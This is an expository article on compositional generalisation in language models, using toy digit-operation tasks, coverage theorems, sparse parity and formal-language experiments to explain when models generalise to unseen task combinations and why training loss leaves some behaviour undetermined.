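# Compositional generalisation in language models: why tasks that need an unseen operation can fail

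## Operations, composed tasks and four ways a task can be new

Compositional generalisation is correct performance on tasks that combine operations in ways not seen in training. For example, a child who can double a number and can subtract seven from a number can double and then subtract seven, even if no one has set that exercise before. Language models can often do something similar, which matters because no training set contains every combination that users will ask for. But some tasks need an operation that was absent from the training data or appeared there only in other contexts, and the training data do not determine what the model will do on those tasks.

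The question predates language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, raised it against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple connected units. They argued that language ability is systematic: people who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. Any native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised an enormous phrase book might be able to say only one of these, because any page of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that speakers build both sentences, and both thoughts, out of the same parts. If a network's internal states lack such parts, its design does not explain why one ability comes with the other. They wanted to know why human minds must be systematic, so a network that became systematic after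 enough training would not have answered them. Later researchers asked the more modest question of whether trained networks generalise in this way. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) tested recurrent networks on SCAN, a set of artificial navigation commands. The best score was 99.8% on a random selection of unseen commands but 20.8% on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training.

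### What training fixes

Virtually all modern language models are transformers, a type of deep neural network, and the most common kind learns by predicting the next word (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, which lowers the average of −log p(next token | earlier tokens) over the training data. No term in that average refers to a rule or a task, and text that never occurs in training contributes nothing to it.

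The *training support* is the set of inputs or tasks that have non-zero probability in the training data. Outside it, a model's behaviour depends on its *inductive bias*, which is whatever in the architecture, starting weights or training procedure leads it to learn one solution that fits the training data rather than another. For example, a transformer can represent word order by each token's position from the start of the text or by the distances between tokens, and either scheme may fit the training data perfectly. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of both kinds to write out their intermediate results. The models that counted positions from the start were more sensitive to steps appearing at test time in positions where they had rarely appeared in training.

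An *operation* is a reusable step that turns an input into an output. Other names for it are primitive, sub-task, skill, atom and module. A *composed task* takes several operations to solve, with later ones using the results of earlier ones. An operation's *position* is its place in the task (first, second and so on), and an *interface* is the point where one operation's output becomes another's input.

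### A thousand tasks on one digit

Take ten operations, A to J, each of which turns a single digit into a single digit. A adds 3 modulo 10, that is, it adds 3 and keeps only the last digit, so that 9 becomes 2. B multiplies by 3 modulo 10. C subtracts the digit from 9. The other seven are arbitrary lookup tables with no arithmetic behind them. J, for instance, works like this:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
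|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of J | 4 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

A task applies three operations in order, chosen from ten with repeats allowed, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tasks. The task (A, B, J) applies A, then B, then J. If the starting digit is 6, A turns it into 9, B turns 9 into 27 and keeps only the last digit, 7, and J turns 7 into the answer, 5. Order matters, since (B, A, J) turns the same 6 into 8, then 1, then 7. The interfaces between operations are as simple as possible because every operation accepts any digit and produces a digit. If an operation produced a letter, the next operation would have no entry for it.

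A model has to work out its task from the prompt. The prompt can name the operations, as in "A B J 6", the format Pruthi and colleagues used in their experiments. Or it can show solved cases (0 gives 6, 4 gives 7, 8 gives 9) and ask what 6 gives. *In-context learning* is picking up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the weights. The model may answer "5" straight away, or it may write "9, 7, 5". The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, here 9 and 7, are its *chain of thought*. Once the model has written the 9, it can use it as input and needs to apply only one operation to get the next digit. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of such a family, in which T steps with D possible operations at each make Dᵀ tasks. The digit example has D = 10 and T =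 3.

The figure of 1,000 counts sequences of operations, and two different sequences can compute the same function. Subtracting from 9 twice restores the original digit, so (C, C, J) and (J, C, C) both compute the same function as J alone. If all ten operations were additions, from "add 0" to "add 9", the thousand sequences would compute only ten functions, because only the total added would matter. A model could then get "unseen" tasks right by recognising functions from training, without composing anything. Pruthi and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. Their transformers that gave only a final answer scored about 0% on unseen sequences when no test sequence shared a function with a training sequence, and roughly 80% when all of them did. The ten operations include arbitrary tables to make such coincidences much rarer.

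### Counting the span

The *span* of the training operations is the set of all tasks that can be built from operations seen in training, each in a position where it was seen. The word is informal here and unrelated to vector spaces. The size of the span is the product of the numbers of different operations seen in each position. If all ten operations occurred in all three positions, the span contains all 1,000 tasks, even if training included only a small fraction of them.

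Now suppose J never occurs in training, at any position. Nine operations remain for each position, so 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 tasks lie inside the span and 271 lie outside it. J occurs once in 243 of those 271 tasks, twice in 27 and three times in one. The share of tasks outside the span grows with task length. With ten steps, one missing operation out of ten would put about 65% of tasks outside (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

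Suppose instead that J occurs in the first and third positions and is missing only from the second. The span then has 10 × 9 × 10 = 900 tasks, and the 100 outside it are those with J in the middle. The model can learn J's table from the other two positions and lacks only evidence that the same table applies at the second step. Most people would assume that it does. In the earlier case, that assumption would not help, because J's table is arbitrary and cannot be worked out from the other nine operations.

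The span describes how a task relates to the training data. It takes experiments to find out whether a given model succeeds on tasks inside the span or fails on tasks outside it.

### Four kinds of novelty

A test task can have a new combination of operations, an operation in a new place, a new length, or an operation that never occurred in training. The table illustrates each with the digit tasks. Place has two rows because an operation can be in a new position or next to a new neighbour.

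| What is new | Training | Test task | Inside the span? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | includes (A, B, D) and (C, B, J) but not (A, B, J) | (A, B, J) | yes |
| Place: position | has J only first or third | (A, J, B) | no |
| Place: neighbour | has A first, B second and J third, but never J straight after B | (A, B, J) | yes |
| Length | has three-step tasks only | (A, B, J, C) | no, as there was no fourth position |
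| Operation | never has J | (A, B, J) | no |

The task (A, B, J) appears three times in the table. How new a test question is depends on the training data, so nobody can tell from the question alone.

Many researchers reserve "compositional generalisation" for new combinations. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), for example, requires every primitive and every rule for combining them to appear in training. A model trained on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" should then be able to handle "jump twice and turn left". A familiar word or phrase can also appear in a new position. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks that were trained on the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence and often made errors when it was the object. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers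 to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) distinguishes lexical generalisation (a word in a new position) from structural generalisation (a phrase structure in a new position, whatever words fill it). Tasks can also be new in length, which corresponds to what Fodor and Pylyshyn called productivity, the capacity to handle indefinitely many sentences. They based their argument on systematicity instead, which does not require idealising to an unlimited capacity. *COGITAO* (2025), a visual reasoning benchmark, tests new combinations separately from length, using unseen pairs of transformations for the first and chains of three for the second.

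New operations are the hardest to define, because someone has to decide what counts as one operation. For a learner that has practised "add 3" and "add 5", "add 4" may be a new operation or a new setting of an old one, whereas J is not a setting of any practised operation. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, classifies problems by the strategy they require. It separates problems that apply a known method to larger instances, problems that combine known skills, and problems that need a new strategy.

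### Why one result does not stand in for another

Abedsoltan and colleagues compared missing pairs with missing positions. Each of their tasks picks three out of ten bits and asks whether an odd number of the three are ones. The model goes through the chosen bits in order and writes a running answer, so an operation here amounts to "take in bit number i". When training left out every task that used both bit 4 and bit 6, though each still occurred without the other, the model's accuracy on the omitted tasks was 96.2%. When training left out every task with bit 5 in second position, accuracy on those tasks was 45.6%, no better than chance. The first set of omitted tasks lies inside the span and the second outside, so either experiment alone would give a misleading picture of how well transformers generalise.

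New pairings of familiar operations may not always be harmless. In *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) trained a small network on Sudoku-like puzzles, each governed by two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. The network was given a symbolic description of the rules, two solved puzzles from which to infer them, or no information about them. To test new pairings, they split the pool into two groups and never combined rules from different groups in a training puzzle, so a whole class of pairs was missing. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved without error.

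| Rule information | New combination | New pairing | New rule, with parts never seen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 98.5 | 67.6 | 34.6 |
| Two solved puzzles | 95.4 | 82.3 | 65.0 |
| None | 65.4 | 63.1 | 52.1 |

The ranking also changes, as the description is the best of the three on new combinations but worse than no information on new rules. When training included other rules that showed the parts of the held-out rules together, accuracy with the description rose from 34.6% to 79.0% on the same test puzzles, which supports the point that a "new" operation can be more or less new. The network had only about a million weights and was not a language model. Its rules also apply to a whole grid at once, so there are no positions to vary. The columns come from different training sets, so the fair comparison for each result is with the bottom row of its own column. Digit tasks also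 need separate tests for new combinations and new operations, but the accuracies here cannot be carried over to them.

Results differ again when the sequence length is new. Pruthi and colleagues trained transformers to write out every step. These models were nearly perfect on unseen sequences of the trained length, but did well on other lengths only when they were close to the trained one.

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating these four kinds of novelty as one. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) blamed the controversy over neural networks partly on the lack of an agreed meaning for "compositional", and proposed five separate tests, including ones for recombination and length. Seven years later, Pruthi and colleagues trace inconsistent findings to the ad hoc ways researchers divided training and test sets. Researchers also use "out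 of distribution" differently. Pruthi and colleagues argue that an unseen combination is truly out of distribution when it computes a function that no training combination computes, whereas *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) puts combinations of trained transformations in a separate category and reserves "out of distribution" for tests in which none of the transformations occurred in training. If the term has its plain meaning of zero or negligible probability under the training data, all four kinds of novelty qualify, and "transformers fail out of distribution" is too vague to be true or false.

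## How training on a few tasks can cover exponentially many

There are 1,000 digit tasks but only 30 ways to put one operation in one position. Each task uses three of these, so a small random sample of tasks will usually include all 30. A learner that can learn the operations one at a time then has what it needs for unseen tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues made this argument precise in a theorem on how many training tasks are enough.

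### The framework and its theorem

In their framework, a task is a list of T choices, θ₁ to θ_T, with D candidates for each choice. The outputs y₁ to y_T come one at a time, and yₜ follows a probability distribution that depends on the input x, the earlier outputs and θₜ. They call this structure autoregressive because each output depends on the earlier ones, as in a language model. In the digit tasks, D is 10, T is 3, and each distribution puts all its probability on a single digit.

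The theorem concerns a learner that trains on n tasks drawn independently and uniformly at random from all Dᵀ. If n is at least D ln(100DT), where ln is the natural logarithm, then with probability at least 99% some learner can go on to perform every task in the family. It needs these assumptions:

- Each position has a finite list of candidate operations.
- No two candidates for a position behave identically, so enough outputs will tell them apart.
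- The data show the output of every step as well as the final answer.
- Each training task comes with unlimited examples.
- At test time the learner sees demonstrations of the new task, as many as it needs.

Under these conditions, the learner works out from each training task how the output at each position depends on what came before, and stores the result as a candidate operation for that position. Suppose it is then given a new task through three solved cases with the steps written out: 0 gives 3, 9, 6; 4 gives 7, 1, 7; and 8 gives 1, 3, 9. For the first position, it looks for a stored operation that turns 0 into 3, 4 into 7 and 8 into 1, and finds A. The second operation has to turn 3 into 9, 7 into 1 and 1 into 3, which is B, and the third matches J. The learner has checked at most 30 stored operations instead of 1,000 tasks, and it never needed to see the full combination (A, B, J)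 in training. If another arbitrary table happened to agree with J on these three digits, the learner would need a few more demonstrations.

### Where the number comes from

This procedure fails only if some operation never appeared in some position. For example, a random task has J in second position with probability 1/D, so n random tasks all lack it with probability (1 − 1/D)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−n/D). Adding this bound over all DT pairs of an operation and a position shows that the probability of missing at least one pair is at most DT · e^(−n/D). Setting that bound to 0.01 and solving for n gives D ln(100DT). The 100 comes from the 1% chance of failure that the theorem allows. For a chance δ, the number is D ln(DT/δ).

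For the digit tasks, 10 ln 3,000 is about 80.1, so 81 of the 1,000 tasks are enough. With six steps, 87 tasks out of a million are enough, and with ten steps, 93 out of ten billion. The number grows slowly with length because a longer training task also shows more operations. It grows faster with the number of operations, since each one appears less often. With 20 operations and three steps, it rises to 174.

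With 81 sampled tasks, it is unlikely that even one pair is missing. Smaller samples miss some pairs but still put most of the family inside the span. For the digit tasks, a given task lies inside the span of n sampled tasks with probability (1 − 0.9ⁿ)³.

| Random training tasks | Pairs missing out of 30, on average | Tasks inside the span, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 28% |
| 20 | 3.6 | 68% |
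| 30 | 1.3 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.15 | 98% |
| 81 | 0.006 | 99.9% |

The theorem's learner keeps a separate list for each position, so it has to see J in all three. A learner that treated J as the same operation in every position would need to see it only once, in any position. The same calculation then gives (D/T) ln(100D), or 24 tasks. Which of these learners transformers more closely resemble is an empirical question.

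### Sparse parity

The paper's main test used sparse parity, the odd-or-even problem described earlier, in which only k of the d bits matter. The model has to infer which ones from examples in the prompt. The written steps give the running parity after each relevant bit, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. If bits 2, 5 and 7 matter, and an input has 1, 1 and 0 in those places, the steps are 1, 0, 0.

Without those steps, the model produces a single output, so T = 1 and every set of k bits is a separate candidate, which makes the number of candidates grow roughly as dᵏ. With the steps written out, there are k outputs and at most d candidates for each, because the running answer changes exactly when the newly added bit is 1. Comparing two successive running answers across several examples can therefore identify that bit, even when the rest of the set is unknown. For d = 15 and k = 7, this replaces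 one choice among 6,435 sets with seven choices among at most 15 bits each. If the 6,435 sets were treated as single-step operations, the theorem's number would be about 86,000 random draws, many times the number of tasks, so there would be no saving.

Abedsoltan and colleagues trained transformers with d = 15 on about 122 tasks. Accuracy on unseen tasks was over 95% for every k from 3 to 7. The last column of the table gives D ln(100DT) with D = 15 and T = k.

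| Bits that matter (k) | Possible tasks | Share seen in training | Tasks needed according to the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 455 | 27% | 127 |
| 4 | 1,365 | 9% | 131 |
| 5 | 3,003 | 4% | 134 |
| 6 | 5,005 | 2.4% | 137 |
| 7 | 6,435 | 1.9% | 139 |

The same training budget remained sufficient when the number of possible tasks grew fourteenfold. However, the families contain far fewer than Dᵀ different tasks. Although 15⁷ is about 171 million, parity does not depend on the order of the bits, so there are only 6,435 different tasks.

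The results also agree with the theorem less closely than the last column suggests. If a model always takes the bits from left to right, bit 15 can only come last, and bit 13 comes first in only one of the 455 tasks with k = 3, the one with bits 13, 14 and 15. A random choice of 122 tasks would omit that task about three times in four. The bits are then spread very unevenly across positions, and the training data probably miss some pairs of bit and position. Average accuracy can still exceed 95% because few test tasks depend on the rare pairs, but the theorem is about getting every task right.

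Transformers failed on unseen parity tasks when they had to give the answer without written steps. To find out what the successful models had learned, Abedsoltan and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. The probes could identify which bit the model was taking in at a given step, so the model had represented the parts of the task separately. *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (Redhardt and colleagues, 2025) also reports, more broadly, that a linear classifier can recover a task's constituents from the hidden activations of networks that generalise to new combinations. A probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Still, a model that had only memorised whole tasks would be unlikely to separate the bits so neatly.

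### Arithmetic and translation

Parity is an unusually tidy problem, so the experiments also covered two other families of tasks. In the arithmetic family, each step either adds or multiplies, so D = 2 and there are 2ᵀ tasks. The theorem's number of training tasks rises only from 16 out of 1,024 for ten steps to 17 out of roughly a million for twenty. Transformers generalised to unseen sequences in this family too. Coverage is easy here because each step has only two candidate operations, so a random task has a given operation in a given position half the time.

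The translation family is closer to ordinary language. Each task takes a text through a chain of languages, with D possible languages at each of T steps. The models again handled chains that were absent from training, but the number of training tasks they needed grew linearly with T rather than logarithmically. With D = 10, going from three steps to six raises the number of training tasks given by the theorem only from 81 to 87, while linear growth doubles the number needed.

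Missing pairs cannot account for this, because longer chains hardly make them more likely. One plausible explanation is the assumption of unlimited examples, under which a learner learns every step perfectly. A real model makes occasional translation errors, and the longer the chain, the lower its error rate must be for the final text to come out right. Linear growth is still far slower than the exponential growth in the number of tasks, but it means that the logarithmic growth for parity should not be assumed to hold for natural language.

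### Composing functions in small transformers

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, had already run an experiment that fits this framework closely. Their inputs were strings of six symbols from an alphabet of ten. Each function was a bijection, a one-to-one lookup table like J, which the model had to apply to every symbol in the string. A task had five positions, each filled by one of four functions specific to that position or by the identity, which leaves the string unchanged. This gave 5⁵ = 3,125 tasks. The prompt named the functions, so the model did not have to infer the task from demonstrations. Every training set contained 100,000 examples, regardless of how many tasks they came from.

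A transformer that wrote out each intermediate string needed training on only 30 to 100 of the 3,125 tasks to perform nearly perfectly on all of them. With D and T both equal to 5, the theorem gives 40. This agreement is more impressive than a good fit within either paper would be, because the two papers used different tasks and specified them differently.

Transformers trained to write only the final string failed to generalise even with 2,000 of the 3,125 tasks. Poor coverage cannot explain this, because 2,000 random tasks will include every function in its position hundreds of times. The models also failed when tasks used two bijections instead of five, after training on 500 of the 625 possible pairs. The published curves make these direct models look slightly better than they are. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the averages probably include tasks from training, and that padding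 with the identity makes some "new" tasks equivalent to old ones, the shortcut described earlier. Without this shortcut, their own direct models scored zero on unseen sequences of bijections.

Ramesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of passes the model makes through its layers. A model that writes out its steps makes a new pass for each step and can reuse the same stored copy of a function. A model that answers directly has to carry out all the steps in sequence within one pass. If it has stored F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can apply F and then G, but the reverse order needs a second copy of each. On a simplified count, direct answers therefore require about L times as many training tasks for compositions of L functions, because the model has to learn each function separately for each step. This modest increase cannot explain a failure with 2,000 tasks.

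The one exception was pairing a bijection with a function that rearranged the six symbols. Training on 250 of the 625 combinations was then enough for direct answers. A bijection changes which symbols appear and a rearrangement changes their positions, so the two hardly interfere, which Ramesh and colleagues suspect is why it worked.

They also studied how the step-by-step models work. In a transformer, attention layers bring together information from different places in the text, and feed-forward layers then process the result at each place. In a one-layer model, attention picked out the name of the next function and the symbol it applied to, which gave the feed-forward layer what it needed to look up the answer. Repeating this step five times handles any sequence of known functions, even one the model has not seen. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found similar reuse in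 small transformers that added numbers modulo a fixed value. The same feed-forward module did the addition whether the prompt gave the numbers directly or through variables, and the models generalised to unseen combinations of variables and numbers.

This reuse did not fully extend to new positions. In the main design, each function belonged to one position. If any function can go in any position, the 20 bijections and the identity make 21⁵ tasks, about 4.1 million. Models trained only on functions in their assigned positions did not generalise to tasks with displaced functions. Adding 100 tasks with displaced functions to the training helped only partly, and accuracy dropped as more functions were out of place. So these models had not learned that a function does the same thing in every position, and they resembled the learner that needs 81 digit tasks more than the one that needs 24. Abedsoltan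 and colleagues found the same in parity when they kept a bit out of one position.

### From "some learner" to gradient descent

The theorem proves only that a successful learner exists. That learner is designed to treat tasks as T separate steps and to store candidates for each one. A transformer starts with random weights, and the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts them during training, will produce separate operations.

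Training on a few tasks sometimes fails to cover the rest. Ramesh and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer per function can compose bijections in a single pass, and their twelve-layer models had more than enough layers to compose five functions. Training still did not find such a solution. They suggest that it instead produced weights that memorise the training compositions. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an open question which training distributions allow gradient descent to efficiently learn the multi-step solutions that transformers can express.

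The choice of network also matters. Ramesh and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, on 50 of the step-by-step tasks. Seven of the twelve LSTM sizes scored over 99% on those 50 tasks, but none exceeded 29% on the others, where guessing would give about 10%. Transformers trained on the same kind of data generalised. The theorem's count of tasks is the same for both architectures, so something in the transformer explains the difference, and Ramesh and colleagues think it is attention.

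A transformer can fail to generalise even when its training set includes every function in every position. One such set had 21 tasks: one for each bijection on its own, with the identity in the other four positions, and one with the identity throughout. Since every function appears in its position, and so does the identity, all 3,125 tasks are inside the span. A transformer trained on these 21 tasks still did poorly on tasks with four or five bijections. Adding ten tasks that combined functions brought it close to success on the whole family, so the model needed examples of operations being combined even though it had already seen each one alone.

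The digit tasks allow an even smaller training set with full coverage, consisting of the ten tasks (A, A, A), (B, B, B) and so on up to (J, J, J). The theorem's learner would succeed with this set. But a model could also fit these data perfectly by applying the first operation three times, and it would then get (A, B, J) wrong. This shortcut fails on randomly sampled tasks, because the first operation doesn't predict the second. The theorem's uniform sampling makes gaps in coverage unlikely, which the proof uses. It also removes regularities that a network might learn instead of the operations, although this plays no part in the proof.

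Uneven sampling raises the number of tasks that even an ideal learner needs. If the rarest pair occurs in a fraction p of the tasks, the bound becomes ln(100DT)/p. With J in the middle of one task in a thousand instead of one in ten, the digit example needs about 8,000 random draws instead of 81. Uneven data can also lower real models' accuracy when every function still occurs in every position. Pruthi and colleagues gradually skewed which functions occurred in which positions, in one direction for training and the other for testing. Accuracy fell steadily as the skew increased, including for models that wrote out their steps. It fell well before any function had disappeared from a position, although by the theorem's standard it should not have changed until then.

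Text from the internet is not a uniform sample of tasks. Ramesh and colleagues give the example of multiplication, which often appears in such text only with numbers of one to three digits. A model may train on millions of these examples and still have little evidence about how to multiply longer numbers. The small experiments show how few tasks can be enough when they are drawn at random from a known list. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, so there is no D or T to put into the formula.

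## Why the training data leave other behaviour open, and what decides it

Suppose a model trained on the digit tasks receives the prompt "A blick J 6", in which the word "blick" is new. Its position suggests that blick is an operation that turns a digit into a digit. There are 10¹⁰ such functions, because each of the ten digits can go to any of ten outputs. All of them fit the training data equally well, since no training example depends on what blick does. A behaviour is *identifiable* if every model that fits the data perfectly shares it, and *unidentifiable* otherwise, so the answer to this prompt is unidentifiable.

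Each distinct solved case in the prompt fixes one entry in blick's table, so k cases leave 10¹⁰⁻ᵏ possible functions, and even nine cases leave the tenth entry open. A learner that assumes more needs fewer cases. If it assumes that no two digits share an output, it starts with 10! functions (about 3.6 million), and nine cases determine the tenth. If it assumes that blick is another name for one of the ten operations it already knows, it starts with only ten functions. If the prompt then shows that blick turns 0 into 4, this rules out A, B and C, which turn 0 into 3, 0 and 9, but not J, which turns 0 into 4. That single case identifies blick as J unless one of the six remaining tables also turns 0 into 4.

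That assumption does not come from the data, and it can be wrong. If blick is an arbitrary eleventh table that happens to agree with J on 0, the same learner will on average get eight of the other nine digits wrong.

Training data can also leave answers open for operations the model has seen. When J occurs only in first and third position, the training data contain none of the 1,000 prompts with J in the middle (100 tasks with ten starting digits each). The data don't require a model to answer these prompts from any table, so there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill in the answers. Even if training omits only (A, B, J), a task inside the span, its ten prompts allow 10¹⁰ sets of answers. A learner can work out (A, B, J) if it assumes that an operation does the same thing in every task. To get J in the middle right, it must also assume that an operation does the same thing in every position.

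### What the training loss leaves out

The general argument comes from *Position* by Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024). The *training loss* is the average that training lowers, and a *prefix* is the run of tokens before the one to be predicted. Write p for the distribution of the training text and q for the model. Grouping the training loss by prefix gives:

average loss = Σ p(prefix) × (average of −log q(next token | prefix))

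The loss is a sum over all prefixes, each weighted by its probability, so a prefix with probability zero adds nothing, whatever the model would write after it. Two models that agree on every prefix with non-zero probability therefore have the same loss, even if they disagree on all the others. More training text does not distinguish them, because it comes from the same distribution. A low loss on held-out text, the usual evidence that a model has generalised, does not distinguish them either.

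Reizinger and colleagues call this *functional non-identifiability*. One might object that it hardly applies to real language models, since almost any string could turn up somewhere on the internet, and so perhaps no prefix has a probability of exactly zero. If every string had some probability, and training reached the exact minimum of the loss, the model's behaviour would be fixed everywhere.

Reizinger and colleagues reply that training only gets close to the minimum loss, and that a model extremely close to it can still behave very differently on rare prompts. Suppose one training prompt in a billion involves blick, and a model gives the correct answer to these prompts a probability of 1% instead of 100%. Each such prompt adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the loss. Averaged over all prompts, the increase is less than five billionths, yet the model is almost always wrong about blick. They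 call a property *ε-non-identifiable* if some model lacks it despite being within ε of the true distribution. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the model's expected loss minus the lowest possible loss.

Reizinger and colleagues prove that in-context learning can be such a property. They build on an earlier result for artificial text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each step. A model that exactly matches the distribution of this text learns in context, given enough solved examples in the prompt. They change this model only on strings that have the form of a prompt with n solved examples, where they make the second most likely answer slightly more likely than the correct one. The KL divergence between the original and changed models is then at most a constant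 times the probability that ordinary text takes this form. That probability shrinks exponentially with n, because the separator between examples has to appear in the right place every time. So for any ε > 0, if n is large enough, some model within ε of the original gives the wrong answer on prompts with n solved examples.

The proof constructs a different model for each prompt length, so it does not produce one model that fails at every length. It also gives no reason to expect that training would find any of these models. Small transformers do learn in context even though their loss is only close to the minimum, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias.

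Finally, *parameter non-identifiability* means that different weights can compute the same function, and the difference may emerge only with further training. Suppose two models both solve all 1,000 digit tasks, but one stores a single copy of J and the other stores a separate copy for each position. No test on these tasks would distinguish them. If further training then changes J's table using only tasks with J in first position, the model with one copy will use the new table in all three positions, while the other may keep the old table in the second and third. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and others in which transformers with the same pre-training loss differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning.

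### Two rules and a broken prompt

In a small experiment, Reizinger and colleagues also trained a five-layer transformer on the language aⁿbⁿ, which consists of the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Two rules define this language: the numbers of a's and b's must match, and no a may come after a b. The training data contained every such string up to 256 symbols long.

A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the rule about order, so it has probability zero in training, but adding "bb" would still satisfy the rule about numbers. Reizinger and colleagues use the term *rule extrapolation* for obeying one rule when the prompt has broken another. Of the 256 possible prompts with eight symbols, only five can begin a string of the language. The other 251 are test prompts on which the training loss places no constraint.

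The transformer balanced the numbers of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs with different random seeds. To show that the loss had not determined this figure, Reizinger and colleagues trained two more kinds of model with extra examples of broken prompts, which ended with one a or one b too many for the "adversarial" models and with equal numbers for the "oracle" models.

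| Training | Loss on held-out strings of the language | Broken prompts completed with equal numbers | Range over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0–0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The losses fall as rule-following rises, but they differ by only about 0.002, while rule-following ranges from 0% to 83%. Because the adversarial and oracle models saw extra data, the comparison shows that weights producing each of the three behaviours exist at nearly the same loss, not that ordinary training reaches all three. The range in the first row is more direct evidence that ordinary training leaves room for variation, because those 20 models were trained on the same strings and differed only in their random seeds.

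The language contains no correct way to finish "abaa", so a model that stops immediately has violated nothing it was trained on, and 43.7% is not strictly a failure rate. Reizinger and colleagues chose the rule about numbers as the one to keep. They point out that the trained transformers kept it far more often than untrained ones, which never did, although the loss did not favour doing so.

### No learner is best for every rule

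*A General Theory for Compositional Generalization* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a "no free lunch" theorem, a type of result showing that no learning method beats all others on every problem. In the paper's setting, two factors describe each piece of data, such as the shape and size of an object in a picture. A composition rule specifies how the data change when either factor changes. Training covers some combinations of the factors, and the learner has to infer the rule for the rest.

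For each possible rule, a learner has some probability of arriving at exactly that rule when it is the true one. The theorem states that the sum of these probabilities over all rules is the same for any two learners that choose from equally many functions. A learner that does better on some rules must therefore do worse on others, and averaged over all rules it does no better than picking a function at random.

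The theorem assumes that each learner fits the combinations it has seen without error, and that the functions available to it include a perfect solution for every possible rule. It also assumes that different functions correspond to different rules, which Fu and colleagues say only simplifies the proof. The most important assumption is that every rule has equal weight in the sum. The theorem also gives no credit to a learner that infers an almost correct rule.

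For blick, equal weight means that all ten billion tables are equally likely, so any guess, including "add 3", has a one in ten billion chance of being right. But people who invent operations are not equally likely to choose every table. Only 100 of the tables have the form "multiply by one digit, add another and keep the last digit". A learner that considers only these can identify blick from its outputs for 0 and 1. It will do very well if operations tend to be arithmetic, but badly if they are arbitrary. The theorem therefore implies that every successful learner relies on assumptions that suit its tasks, but it does not establish whether transformers have such assumptions. Fu and colleagues also prove that some problems become solvable under suitable conditions on the task.

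### How architecture affects the outcome

If the data leave several behaviours open, inductive bias must determine which one the model learns, and architecture is part of that bias. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extended the aⁿbⁿ experiment to six artificial languages, each defined by two rules, and five kinds of network. The simplest network, a linear model, could not learn the languages properly. The table shows how often the other four networks kept one rule when the prompt had broken the second. An xLSTM is a recent extension of the LSTM, and Mamba is a newer design without attention. "Chance" is the score of a model that picks every symbol at random.

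| Rule to keep | Rule broken by the prompt | Chance | Transformer | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | Starts with b | 50.0% | 44.5% | 86.2% | 67.9% | 59.1% |
| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 50.0% | 6.7% | 100% | 100% | 95.9% |
| As many a's as b's | a's before b's | 15.4% | 65.7% | 37.6% | 43.8% | 29.6% |
| Square brackets pair and nest | Round brackets pair and nest | 12.7% | 98.0% | 54.3% | 68.9% | 64.4% |
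| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | a's, then b's, then c's | 0.3% | 18.7% | 6.8% | 11.6% | 9.9% |
| Square brackets pair | Round brackets pair | 12.7% | 98.0% | 100% | 76.7% | 68.4% |

No architecture does best on every language. Transformers lead on three and are close behind the LSTM on a fourth, but they fall below chance on the two that require an even number of a's. They followed the even-number rule on only 39.3% and 15.8% of ordinary prompts, so they had not learned it, and their low scores are not purely failures of extrapolation. Their test loss did not reveal this. On the first of these two languages, the transformer's loss was 0.277 and the LSTM's was 0.276, yet the LSTM followed the rule on 92.6% of ordinary prompts.

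The aⁿbⁿ row is the clearest comparison, since all four architectures followed both rules perfectly on ordinary prompts. The transformer had the highest test loss of the four (0.022 against 0.019) but kept the rule about numbers most often, so picking the model with the lowest test loss would have picked one that extrapolated less well.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Each result comes from only five runs, and Mészáros and colleagues reported the highest rule-following accuracies they recorded in a run. They also counted only completions that the model had ended. This may partly explain why their transformers reached 65.7% on aⁿbⁿ, while those of Reizinger and colleagues averaged 43.7%.

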